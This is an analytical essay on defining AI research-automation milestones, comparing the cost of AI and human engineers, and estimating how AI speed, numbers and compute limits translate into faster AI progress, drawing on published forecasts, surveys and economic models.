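Any comparison of what an AI and a person cost for the same result has to include the AI's failed attempts. Each of Claude's RE-Bench attempts cost about $10, but its score came from choosing the best of 128. Choosing was free because the benchmark scores attempts automatically. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, OpenAI obtained a score with five attempts per problem. Binksmith and colleagues rejected that score because engineers fixing real software don't usually have the hidden tests that show which attempt worked.

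Having a person check the results adds $480 per attempt in the example, enough to make the AI more expensive than the engineer. Review is likely to matter less on long projects. The Redwood Research essay describes two large software projects on which the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, from instructions that took an hour or two to write. The essay also predicts large benefits from having a person give the AI tips for about 15 minutes a day. At $120 an hour, two hours of instructions cost $240 and each day's tips cost $30, which are small amounts compared with a $20,000 budget for a month's task. Reading the finished code properly could cost much more.

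An outside customer has to pay the list price, but the cost to the company that built the AI depends on what else it could do with the chips. If they would otherwise sit idle, an extra attempt costs little more than the electricity. If customers would pay the full list price for the same capacity, the company gives up that revenue, and the relevant cost is again close to $8,000. It could be higher still if researchers are waiting to use the chips for a valuable experiment.

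Counting the cost of experiments makes the condition harder to meet for an AI that wastes them. The Redwood author found that his agents used resources inefficiently on a difficult AI research task and spent a lot of time waiting for runs to finish. But it can also make the condition easier to meet. Suppose a project needs $100,000 of experiments whoever does it. A week of an engineer's work would bring the total to $104,800, and an AI that cost five times as much as the engineer would bring it to $124,000, only 18% more. Google might well consider those totals "approximately comparable", although the AI's labour is far more expensive.

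The comparison also has to count the same expenses for the AI and the person. Binksmith and colleagues say that their human costs on RE-Bench include renting the chips that the tasks need, but they don't say whether Claude's costs do. Claude's 128 half-hour attempts could occupy those chips for up to 64 hours, compared with eight for the person. The reported costs are $1,300 and $1,500, close enough that chip rental could determine which was cheaper.

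Hiring one top expert can cost less than paying for several attempts and keeping the best. METR could reach a score of 1.27 on RE-Bench by taking the best of eight human attempts, at a cost of about $10,000. A person at the 90th percentile scored 1.22 in a single eight-hour attempt. Unless that person charged several times as much as the median expert, hiring them would get nearly the same score for far less money. Binksmith and colleagues note that the human costs at high scores may be too high for this reason, which would make AI look cheaper relative to people than it is.

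I expect a company to compare the AI's cost with the price of the cheapest person or group who could deliver the same result in time. In the example, an ordinary engineer can do the job for $6,800, so the star's $22,000 is the wrong comparison. The star's price would apply to work that only the star can do.

### The case for comparing costs

A parity condition marks the point at which a company can start saving money by replacing people with AI. If the AI costs more than people, the company needs another reason to switch, such as a race with competitors or a special need for speed.

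Checking the condition also doesn't require forecasting budgets or staff. An AI that fails the superhuman coder definition can meet it if the company buys more chips, but the extra chips don't change the cost of a finished task or the result of a parity test. Outsiders can look up wages and list prices, and measure the success rate of any publicly sold model. They still have to estimate the costs of review and experiments, but not how many engineers the company would have employed without AI.

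Requiring cost parity also rules out achievements that are too expensive to repeat, such as the opening case, in which an AI does a week of engineering work at 100 times an engineer's pay.

### Objections to cost parity

A company racing for a lead may pay far more for AI work than it would pay people in wages. It can't always hire more top researchers, whatever salary it offers, and finishing a project a month early may be worth much more than its labour cost. OpenAI's heaviest users already run up inference bills of more than seven times a researcher's daily cost, at list prices. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said his team's compute costs far exceed its employee costs, according to Fortune (2026). Neither case proves that companies pay more than wages for the same work, because OpenAI's agents may be doing several people's work and a deep learning team's compute bill probably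 includes a lot of training and experiments.

The objection is most serious for a safety policy. Google recommends strong security for models at automation level 1 because someone with enough computing power could use one to reach much more dangerous capabilities quickly. A well-funded thief could do the same with a model that cost three times a Google researcher's pay, but that model might not meet the cost clause. Google's "acceleration level 1" partly fills the gap because it has no cost clause, but it applies only after AI has substantially sped up AI progress, and Google recommends a lower level of security for it.

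A defender of parity can reply that the condition identifies when almost any company would switch, not when the first one will. Forecasters interested in the first company can allow a higher price, as the Forecasting Research Institute does by setting its limit at five times human cost. Davidson's profit condition is more flexible because the acceptable price rises with the value of the work, but that value would be very hard for outsiders to estimate.

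Cost parity for one AI worker also doesn't determine how many a company can run. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed estimates that existing GPUs could replace only about 1% of the world's knowledge workers, even if language models could do every white-collar task. Yet on the tasks that models could complete reliably, they cost less than a tenth as much as a software engineer. If every employer tried to switch at once, the price of compute would presumably rise until many of them no longer saved money.

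The arithmetic is less restrictive for a single AI company. At parity with an engineer who costs $240,000 a year, the $1.5 billion in the earlier superhuman coder example would buy the work of 6,250 engineers. That is a lot of extra labour for a company that employs 1,000, but far less than the 900,000 that the superhuman coder definition requires. A forecaster can therefore conclude from parity that automation has become worthwhile, but not that research is about to speed up dramatically.

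A low price doesn't guarantee speed either. The slow AI from the opening case passes unless the definition also has a speed condition, like Lifland and Jurkovic's. If an AI costs much less than a person, its operators may be able to spend the difference on making it faster. In Dean's example, running each copy 30 times faster takes about fifteen times as much hardware per token. An AI that did the work at a fifteenth of human cost could therefore generate tokens 30 times faster and still cost no more than a person, although its task speed would rise less because it would have to wait for experiments. If an AI only just matches human cost, any extra spending on speed would make it more expensive than a person.

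## Definitions that give no cost figure

A cost parity test requires deciding how to count failed attempts, human review and the company's own chips. Definitions without a cost figure avoid most of this accounting, but only some ignore cost altogether. METR's time horizon and some companies' safety thresholds concern only what an AI can do. The Automated Coder (AC) milestone depends on whether a company would choose the AI over its engineers, and other milestones depend on how much AI speeds up research. A very expensive AI can fail either of these last two kinds of test.

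### Ability at any price

For its headline time horizons, METR lets a model keep working until more tokens stop improving the results. Lifland told AXRP that METR has no specific rule about how many resources an AI may use on a task.

Running a model to this plateau measures its ability independently of the tester's budget. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o levelled off at a time horizon of around ten minutes, while GPT-5 exceeded two hours when given enough tokens. No practical amount of extra spending would have closed that gap, so it reflects a difference in ability. But reaching the plateau can be expensive, as Ord argues from METR's data, so a model with a 16-hour time horizon may be too expensive for anyone to use on 16-hour tasks.

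Some safety thresholds also set no limit on what the AI could cost or how long it could take. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 treated a superhuman research scientist agent as one sign that a model had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, for self-improvement.

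If a model could do a year of an entry-level researcher's work for $24 million, 100 times the cost of an engineer at Ord's rate, Google's threshold would exclude it because of the clause about comparable costs. The model would probably count under Anthropic's 2025 wording, though that wording doesn't settle whether a company can "fully automate" a job if it could never afford to. Anthropic would have to decide, and its decision would determine whether it imposes stricter safeguards on itself.

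### The Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project introduced the AC in December 2025 as an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) frames the test as a choice between laying off all the human software engineers and giving up AI for software engineering.

The test compares AI working without engineers to engineers working without AI. Companies are unlikely ever to have to choose between the two, because they can keep both, and Lifland told AXRP that engineers would still be useful after the AC arrives. In the comparison, he ignores the disruption engineers would face if they suddenly had to go back to working without AI.

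Relying heavily on AI isn't enough to meet the definition, even if engineers are right when they say they couldn't work without their agents. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra compares the situation to farming. Farmers who gave up all their machines would probably lose well over 90% of their yields, but the machines would produce nothing on their own, so a farm forced to choose would keep the farmers. Cotra thinks AI research is in a similar position, because agents left to themselves would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks.

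This also makes the test hard to check by experiment. Filan, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, said that METR was struggling to measure how much AI speeds up programmers because no one wanted to stop using it. One side of the AC comparison is a whole company of engineers who have stopped using AI.

### What the choice implies about cost

The definition of an AC sets no ratio between the cost of the AI and the cost of a person. The forecasting model behind it does limit compute, according to a footnote in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update. An AC in the model must be as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's compute.

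The company in the earlier example has 1,000 engineers and spends $30 billion a year on compute, so the 5% limit lets it spend $1.5 billion a year replacing them. That is $1.5 million per engineer-year, or $750 an hour, which is generous because an engineer costs $120 an hour. The superhuman coder (SC) has the same 5% limit, but it allows the company only 83 cents for an hour of an engineer's work. The permitted price is 900 times higher for the AC because the AI has to replace one workforce instead of the equivalent of 900.

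Choosing between AI and engineers can lead to a different conclusion from applying the 5% limit. The table shows four hypothetical AIs, each able to do all of this company's coding to the same standard as its engineers. Costs are per hour of engineers' work replaced. The engineers cost $240 million a year.

| AI | Yearly cost of replacing the staff | Share of compute | Meets the 5% version? | Would the company choose it? |
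|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, $120 an hour | $240 million | 0.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Human speed, $500 an hour | $1 billion | 3.3% | Yes | Only if the extra $760 million buys something |
| Human speed, $12,000 an hour | $24 billion | 80% | No | No |
| A tenth of human speed, $120 an hour | $240 million | 0.8% | Perhaps | Probably not |

The AI in the first row is an AC but far from an SC. It works no faster than a person and costs the same as the engineers. It is still the better choice because it can work through the night, finishing a 40-hour task in under two days instead of a week.

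The $500 AI is within the 5% limit, but a company that cared only about getting the same code written would keep its engineers and save $760 million. It might still choose the AI if it wanted the code sooner or couldn't hire enough good engineers. The choice resembles Davidson's profit condition in this respect.

At $12,000 an hour, 5% of the company's compute budget would buy the work of only about 62 engineers. Replacing all 1,000 engineers would use most of its chips and leave little for training or experiments. If the price later fell to $120 an hour, the AC would arrive then, although the ability had existed for some time.

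The slow AI is harder to classify. Even working day and night, it needs about two and a half weeks for a task that takes an engineer one week. The company could run six times as many agents within the 5% limit, but they would help only with work that can be split into independent pieces.

A footnote in the December update applies the same reasoning to the time horizon. Under what it calls the natural interpretation, a model has a time horizon of a given length if you would do better to use the model for coding tasks much shorter than that and hire a person for tasks much longer. A model that could do a week's work only at 100 times an engineer's pay would not have a week-long time horizon in this sense, though METR might well measure its time horizon as a week.

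### Why the project moved from the SC to the AC

The project has explained the change only briefly. The December update notes that the AC "has a weaker efficiency requirement". Lifland told AXRP that there were various reasons but didn't go through them.

The AI Futures Model's design suggests why its definition gives no cost figure. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast relied on its definition of a superhuman coder (SC) to specify how much labour the company had gained. The newer model instead calculates how much AI speeds up coding as the AI improves, so it can start from an easier milestone without building that number into the definition.

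The project also redefined its superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in December 2025 but kept the name. The new SAR must match a staff made up entirely of researchers as skilled as the company's best, but it need not be 30 times faster or more numerous. It may use 1% of the company's compute for choosing and interpreting experiments, and it must also qualify as an AC within the separate 5% limit. The share for coding is larger because companies currently spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments. Because the definition changed, SAR dates in two of the project's forecasts may refer to different milestones.

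The change from SC to AC can also mislead readers who compare forecasts, because the AC is an easier milestone and should arrive sooner even if nobody's expectations have changed. When the project compared its old and new models in December, it used the SC for both. With median settings and the same assumption about how the time horizon grows, the SC date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Using an AC date for the new model would have made the delay look shorter.

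Although an AC could in principle work at human speed, the forecasters expect it to be faster. Before an AI can replace every engineer, it must be able to do the coding task that is hardest for AI, and by then it will probably be much better than people at most of the others. An August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project uses the full model with median settings to estimate that AI will be making coding about 32 times faster when the AC arrives. Kokotajlo uses a factor of 20 in a simpler calculation. The project expects the true figure to be somewhat lower than the model's, which ignores the possibility that AI will do some coding tasks less efficiently than people. An AC can thus be inefficient at some tasks and still be worth having overall.

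The simpler calculation shows how much the date depends on this expected speed-up. It subtracts 1 from the current speed-up, since a speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference, and assumes the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 in August 2026 and a doubling time of five months. To reach a speed-up of 20, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Reaching 32 takes about 25 months.

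The estimate of the present speed-up matters far more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, while an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The same calculation reaches 20 in about 13 months if it starts from 4, and in nearly four years if it starts from 1.04. Kokotajlo acknowledges that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their speed-up, and METR thinks its figure was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

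### Measuring the effect on research

Some definitions are based on how quickly research advances rather than on a comparison with a workforce. Anthropic has used a sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress as a threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model could reach the Critical level either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, if it kept up that pace for several months.

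Cost matters to these definitions only through its effect on how much research speeds up. An AI that uses half the company's chips leaves fewer for experiments, so it has to make up for the lost experiments before it speeds anything up. But if the company spent an extra $10 billion on chips to run the AI, the AI could meet the definition without that spending counting against it. More chips speed up research whether or not AI is doing the work, so anyone applying the definition has to estimate how fast progress would have been with the same chips and no AI.

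In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks would fall by less than 25%. A company whose agents could maintain 80% of its previous pace on their own would meet this definition. It would not if equally able agents were so expensive to run that the company had to take chips from experiments and its pace fell to 60%.

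Cotra calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary" and places it on a scale with three named points. At "adequacy", AI can make some progress without people, however slowly. At "parity", a company would lose more progress by giving up its AI than by giving up its people, which is close to the AC test but covers all of AI research. At "supremacy", removing the people would make research go faster. She thinks that changing a definition can easily double or triple a median forecast of only a few years.

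Progress can also be measured by the share of research that AI has automated. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the tasks so quickly that people are always the bottleneck. If *f* is the share automated, labour speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). He estimates that the share in January 2026 is between 25% and 50%, which gives a factor of 1.33 to 2, while a share of 99% gives a factor of 100.

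The formula works only if the AI is fast and the company can afford to use it on every task it is able to do. If tasks follow one another and the AI does its share *s* times faster than people, the speed-up is:

*1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)*

If 99% of the work is automated and the AI is ten times faster than people, the overall speedup is about 9x, not 100x. If the AI works at human speed, there is no speedup. Kwa's assumption is reasonable for a forecast in which AI becomes vastly more efficient, and parallel copies can make up for some slowness. But someone who announced 99% automation without giving the AI's speed would leave out most of what a forecaster needs to know.

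### The measures that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in September 2026

OpenAI's description of its automated research intern sets no limit on price or speed. It uses the "few days" a skilled researcher would need as a measure of how hard the tasks are, so an agent that took two weeks to do a three-day task would still fit the description.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude "leads". This percentage doesn't show what the work cost or how long it took. Cost can still affect the result, because Claude's share includes only work that Anthropic has actually given it. If Claude could lead a project but cost too much, the project would presumably go to a person and wouldn't add to Claude's share.

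The share can also rise without Claude replacing anyone. Suppose a company's staff lead 100 projects a month, and cheap AI makes it worthwhile to run another 30 minor ones that nobody would have bothered with otherwise. If AI leads all 30 and each project counts equally, its share goes from zero to 23%, while people do the same work as before. The extra projects may be useful, but 23% would overstate how much human work the AI had taken over.

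### The case for leaving cost out

The strongest reason to ignore cost is that an AI may be dangerous while it is still far too expensive to replace anyone. At $24 million per engineer-year, a project that would take ten engineers a year costs $240 million. No company would run its research department at that price, but a government might pay it for a single result it badly wanted. A company might too, since it can apply one important discovery to every model it trains afterwards.

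The cost may also fall quickly once someone has shown that the ability exists. Companies need time to strengthen their security and governments need time to pass laws, so they may be too late if they start only when the AI becomes cheap.

Leaving cost out also makes some definitions easier to check. An outside tester with access to a model can measure whether it completes a task, but can't see what the company pays to run it, how many chips are idle or what else the company would have used the chips for. A company that wanted to avoid meeting a threshold with a cost clause could choose the accounting that made its AI look most expensive, and outsiders would struggle to challenge the result.

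This advantage applies mainly to tests of ability. Outsiders would find it at least as hard to establish whether a company would give up its engineers, or how fast its research would have gone without AI. Even ability is becoming harder to test as AI improves. Kokotajlo notes in the December 2025 update that longer tasks cost METR much more to build, and that METR must also pay skilled people to attempt them.

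### Milestones that nobody notices

A company may reach a milestone based on ability alone without any effect on research, as with the AI that costs 100 times an engineer's pay. Cotra expects much the same of her adequacy milestone. She expects the first AI that can barely do research alone to do it badly and slowly, so nobody will hand over the work to find out whether it can. She thinks AI probably hasn't reached adequacy, but she wouldn't be "totally shocked" to learn that it had.

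This is a serious problem for a forecast that treats such a milestone as the start of a takeoff. The AC is less exposed to it, because an AI that nobody would use can't qualify, but the problem can still arise. When the company in the table gains an AI that works at human speed and costs $120 an hour, it could keep its engineers and spend another $240 million on agents. It would then have about twice as much coding labour, but if its researchers were already waiting for chips to run their experiments, progress might hardly change. The project forecasts that coding will be 20 or 32 times faster by then, but the definition doesn't require this. Thresholds based on the pace of research avoid the problem entirely, but they detect an acceleration only after it has begun.

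A safety threshold is meant largely to give early warning, because a warning that comes after research has sped up leaves little time to act. An ability threshold can therefore be defended even if nothing else changes on the day a model crosses it. This defence is weaker if the AI stays too expensive to use for years, because the company then maintains strict safeguards for little benefit and may take the next warning less seriously.

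Testers could reduce the conflict by publishing two results for each model: the best it can do at any price, which a safety team could act on, and the best it can do for what a person would cost, which a takeoff forecaster could use. The gap between them would also show how much cheaper the AI would have to become.

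## How speed and numbers turn into faster research

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) gives a company 900 times as many hours of research labour as its human staff provides, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI software to improve only 25 times as fast as with people alone. For the superhuman coder (SC), they expect it to improve 5 times as fast. How labour turns into progress determines whether a takeoff needs fast and plentiful AI, or whether AI that only matches a person's speed and cost would be enough.

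### How Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate 25

They start with the human staff and turn it into an SAR workforce in four steps.

| Change | Effect on progress | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster | 7 | Polls about having less compute |
| 30 times as many workers | 3 (range 1.5 to 6) | The forecasters' own judgement |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (range 1.25 to 5) | A survey of eight people |
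| The workers are less varied | About 0.5 (range 0.25 to 0.95) | A "wild" guess |
| Total | 26 (range 8 to 139) | |

In the first step, making workers 30 times faster speeds up research only about 7 times, because the chips that run their experiments don't get faster. The chips do only a day's computing while a fast worker does a month's thinking, so each worker has a thirtieth of the usual experiment compute per hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this cuts progress per hour of work to 22% of normal, and 30 times 22% is roughly 7.

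The 22% comes from thin evidence. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast their research would go with a tenth of the compute. The median answer was 60% of the current pace, with a range from 20% to 100%. An informal Twitter poll got 185 answers, but it was about having ten times *more* compute. The median answer was near the top of the range "1.2 to 2 times faster". Research at leading AI companies probably depends more on compute than these people's work does, so the forecasters lowered the 60% to 40%, then extrapolated from a tenfold cut in compute to a thirtyfold one.

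If every tenfold cut had the same proportional effect, a thirtyfold cut would leave 26% of the normal pace, rather than 22%. That would raise the first factor from 7 to 8 and the total from 26 to about 29. The adjustment from 60% to 40% matters more, because at 60% the first factor would be 14 and the total about 52. At 20%, the most pessimistic answer in the Slack poll, the total would be about 10.

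The factor of 2.5 for quality comes from the forecasters' survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median respondent thought a company whose staff were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times faster than one whose staff were all average. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a real company, with its mix of abilities, already progresses 2.5 times faster than the all-average one, which leaves another factor of 2.5 to gain (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25).

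### What five researchers said

The forecasters trust the result partly because the survey mentioned earlier, on having 30 fast copies of every employee, led to almost the same number. In the survey interviews, held in March 2024 and reported in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies estimated how long a given amount of AI progress would take with the copies.

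| Researcher | Normal time → time with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years → 2; 10 years → 4 or 5; 30 years → 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years → 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years → 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years → 0.3; 10 years → 3 or 4 | 10, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years → 1; 10 years → 1 or 2 | 3, rising to 5 or 10 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland put the average multiple at about 5. They double it because the question covered all AI progress, and about half of that comes from bigger training runs, which the copies wouldn't speed up. They then multiply by 2.5 because every SAR is as good as the best researcher, and get 24.

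The match between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the same 2.5 and only the first includes a reduction for lack of variety. The interviewees imagined copies of all their colleagues, which would be only as varied as the present staff, so the second calculation should arguably include the same reduction. Multiplying by 0.5 would lower its result from 24 to 12.

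Forethought also found its five interviewees through professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The copies in the scenario ran on compute beyond the company's normal supply, so the answers don't test the SAR's limit of 5% of compute.

### Where the 5 for coders comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that an SC makes coding about 100 times faster, but it does much less for the other parts of research. If coding took half the time and nothing else changed, even instant coding would only double the pace. The rest of their estimate comes from using cheap coding to get more out of the company's chips:

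| Use of the extra coding labour | Factor |
|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

The first factor is the largest, and it depends on speed. A company normally splits its chips between teams because each team spends a lot of time writing code. Giving the best team all the chips instead of a fifth might make it only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With SCs, the next experiment is ready almost as soon as the last one ends, so having all the chips could make the team about 5 times faster.

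The factors combine to 5.8, which the forecasters round down to 5. This method probably overestimates the speed-up. When the forecasters used a longer, similar list for the SAR, they got 417 and rejected it as too high. Similarly, the Forethought interviewees' estimates for separate improvements multiply to an average of 14, nearly three times the speed-up they gave when asked directly. If the SC estimate is inflated to the same degree, the true figure would be about 2. However, the list leaves out any help the SC gives with choosing experiments.

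### Why speed is worth more than copies

Extra people can't shorten a chain of steps that depend on each other, and large groups also have to coordinate. One of Forethought's interviewees said that engineers can create work for each other, such as code reviews, and that adding more of them can slow a project down.

Economists often represent this loss with an exponent λ, so that *n* times as many people produce *n*^λ times as much. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times the staff to double its output. A 30-fold gain in speed then raises output as much as having 900 times the staff, because the square root of 900 is 30. Lifland's figure of 27,000 for an SC implies this exponent, since an SC also has 30 times as many agents, and 30 times 900 is 27,000.

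| Exponent λ | Staff equal to 30 times the speed | Staff equal to an SC's speed and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss) | 30 times | 900 times |
| 0.7 | 130 times | 3,900 times |
| 0.5 | 900 times | 27,000 times |
| 0.4 | 4,900 times | 148,000 times |

So the 27,000 figure depends heavily on the exponent. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an exponent of 0.4 as around the harshest penalty they had heard of, and thinks it came from studies of software engineering.

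The conversion also assumes that the exponent stays the same however large the staff becomes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, and that a forecast also needs to estimate how quickly technology improves our ability to use many researchers at once. If extra staff eventually stop helping, perhaps no number of ordinary workers could equal one workforce at 30 times the speed.

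The conversion also counts only labour, not experiment compute, so 27,000 times the labour could still produce only a modest speed-up. In the SAR estimate, which does account for compute, making workers 30 times faster speeds up research by a factor of 7, while having 30 times as many workers speeds it up by a factor of 3. If returns to adding workers kept diminishing at the same rate, the company would need about 400 times as many workers to match the gain from speed.

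### Tasks that AI doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, holds that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies it to the takeoff forecast. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities and AI helps little with ten of them, which make up 1% of the work. However fast the other 190 become, research can't go more than 100 times faster, yet the forecast's multipliers eventually reach 2,000.

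A commenter pointed out that an SAR is, by definition, at least as good as the best human at the whole job and 30 times faster. Even the ten stubborn activities would go 30 times faster, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. The essay's author accepted that the objection came mainly from misreading the milestones.

This reply works only because the definition includes speed. If the AI were as good as the best researcher but worked at human speed, any of the ten activities that couldn't be split up would take as long as before, and the limit would still be 100.

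The reply doesn't help the SC either, since the SC covers only coding. The benefit of faster coding depends on how well abundant code can make up for a shortage of other research inputs, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. At 0, code and the other inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like chassis and tyres. Above 1, enough of one can largely replace the other. The table shows the effect if coding takes half of researchers' time and nothing else speeds up.

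| Elasticity of substitution | 8 times as much code | 100 times as much code | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 (equivalent to Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 10 | None |

Kwa uses the last row to interpret Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. The first row uses an estimate that *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) reports for AI-written code and human review in ordinary software development. The rows differ by a factor of about two for today's AI but by a factor of eight for an SC, so a formula that fits today's AI may be badly wrong for an SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 5 falls between the last two rows. To reach it, coders would have to make up for some of what Amdahl's law treats as fixed, which they could do by running smaller and less wasteful experiments.

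*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of technical progress that people in this debate often confuse. One gets more AI research out of each unit of compute, and the other reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Speed and numbers come from the first kind, and they don't help with tasks that the AI can't do at all.

### Can labour replace experiments?

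An SAR can do every research task, but it still has to wait for experiments to run on the available chips. Most of Forethought's interviewees said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said that experiments were already queuing for compute.

Those who expect a large speed-up think better researchers can learn more from each experiment by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping failing runs early and testing more ideas on small models. Sceptics reply that results from small models can mislead. One interviewee gave the example of training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 but may not improve its much smaller predecessor, GPT-2, so a team that experimented only on small models might have discarded the idea.

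Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they looked at how much more compute companies used per employee. Their data were 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

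The answer depended on how they counted compute. When they counted all research compute alike, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments the company could run at close to the scale of its newest models, which need more compute as models grow, they estimated −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

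Suppose labour and compute count equally at the start, and a company's labour grows 900-fold while its compute stays the same. Its research effort grows about 300-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, grows 30-fold if it is 1, and doubles if it is 0.5. If the elasticity is 0, research effort doesn't grow at all.

The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments a company could run is therefore constant in their data, although it is central to their second model. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes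 and complements.

Kokotajlo and Lifland implicitly take a middle position in their estimate for speed. They assume that every tenfold cut in compute has the same proportional effect, which amounts to an elasticity of 1. Suppose a tenfold cut reduces progress to 40%. With an elasticity of 1, working 30 times faster speeds up progress by a factor of 8, and further labour always helps. With an elasticity of 0.5, the factor is 5, and further labour can never raise it above 6. Because 8 and 5 are so close, a poll about one tenfold cut is little help in deciding which elasticity is correct. But the limit of 6 would leave almost no room for the factor of 3 from extra copies.

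If compute is that tight, better judgement may help more than speed or numbers. In the survey of eight, the choice of experiments alone accounted for a 3.25-fold difference between a company of the best researchers and one of average researchers. The commenter who replied to the Amdahl's law essay believes that much better judgement and flawless coding could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful, which is far beyond anything the surveys measured.

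### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland ask what would happen if researchers were slower. Their post compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Today's median | Today's mix | The world's 100 best |
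| Computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, expects that NormalCorp would need a tenth of a year or less to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. He argues that if losing that much labour would slow progress at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up by a similar factor. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a 20-fold speedup.

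Few people would expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp, but anyone who thinks compute is the only real constraint should, because both have the same amount of it.

But losing labour may slow research much more than gaining labour speeds it up. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times the usual water would barely increase the harvest. Greenblatt replies that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and both labour and compute still matter, so today's balance between them is unlikely to be special.

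One of the two objections commenters made to this is that the number of experiments near the frontier may be what matters, and that number hasn't grown ten-million-fold, because frontier models have grown too. The reply in the comments is that an automated company could aim for a much smaller training run and do many experiments close to that size. Shrinking the run about a thousandfold would set the company back a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it might soon regain.

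The other objection is that research methods have adapted to the present mix of people and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and would struggle to use them. If it had developed under those conditions, it would rely far more on automated searches and might not be nearly so slow. This weakens the inference from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp, because part of SlowCorp's trouble comes from the sudden change rather than the lack of labour. Another commenter accepted the general argument but thought a 10-fold speedup was more likely than a 20-fold one, because so many workers would be difficult to coordinate.

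The thought experiment makes it hard to believe that labour matters little. It can't show whether the factor is 5 or 25, because nobody has observed a company like SlowCorp either.

### Whether a speed-up sustains itself

A company's research could become five times faster and then slow down again as ideas get harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* concludes that this would probably happen once AI had completely automated the research, because AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. It adds that limited compute and months-long training runs would probably slow the process.

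Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's AI already meets the condition. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

1. how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
2. how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

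They set the first to about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

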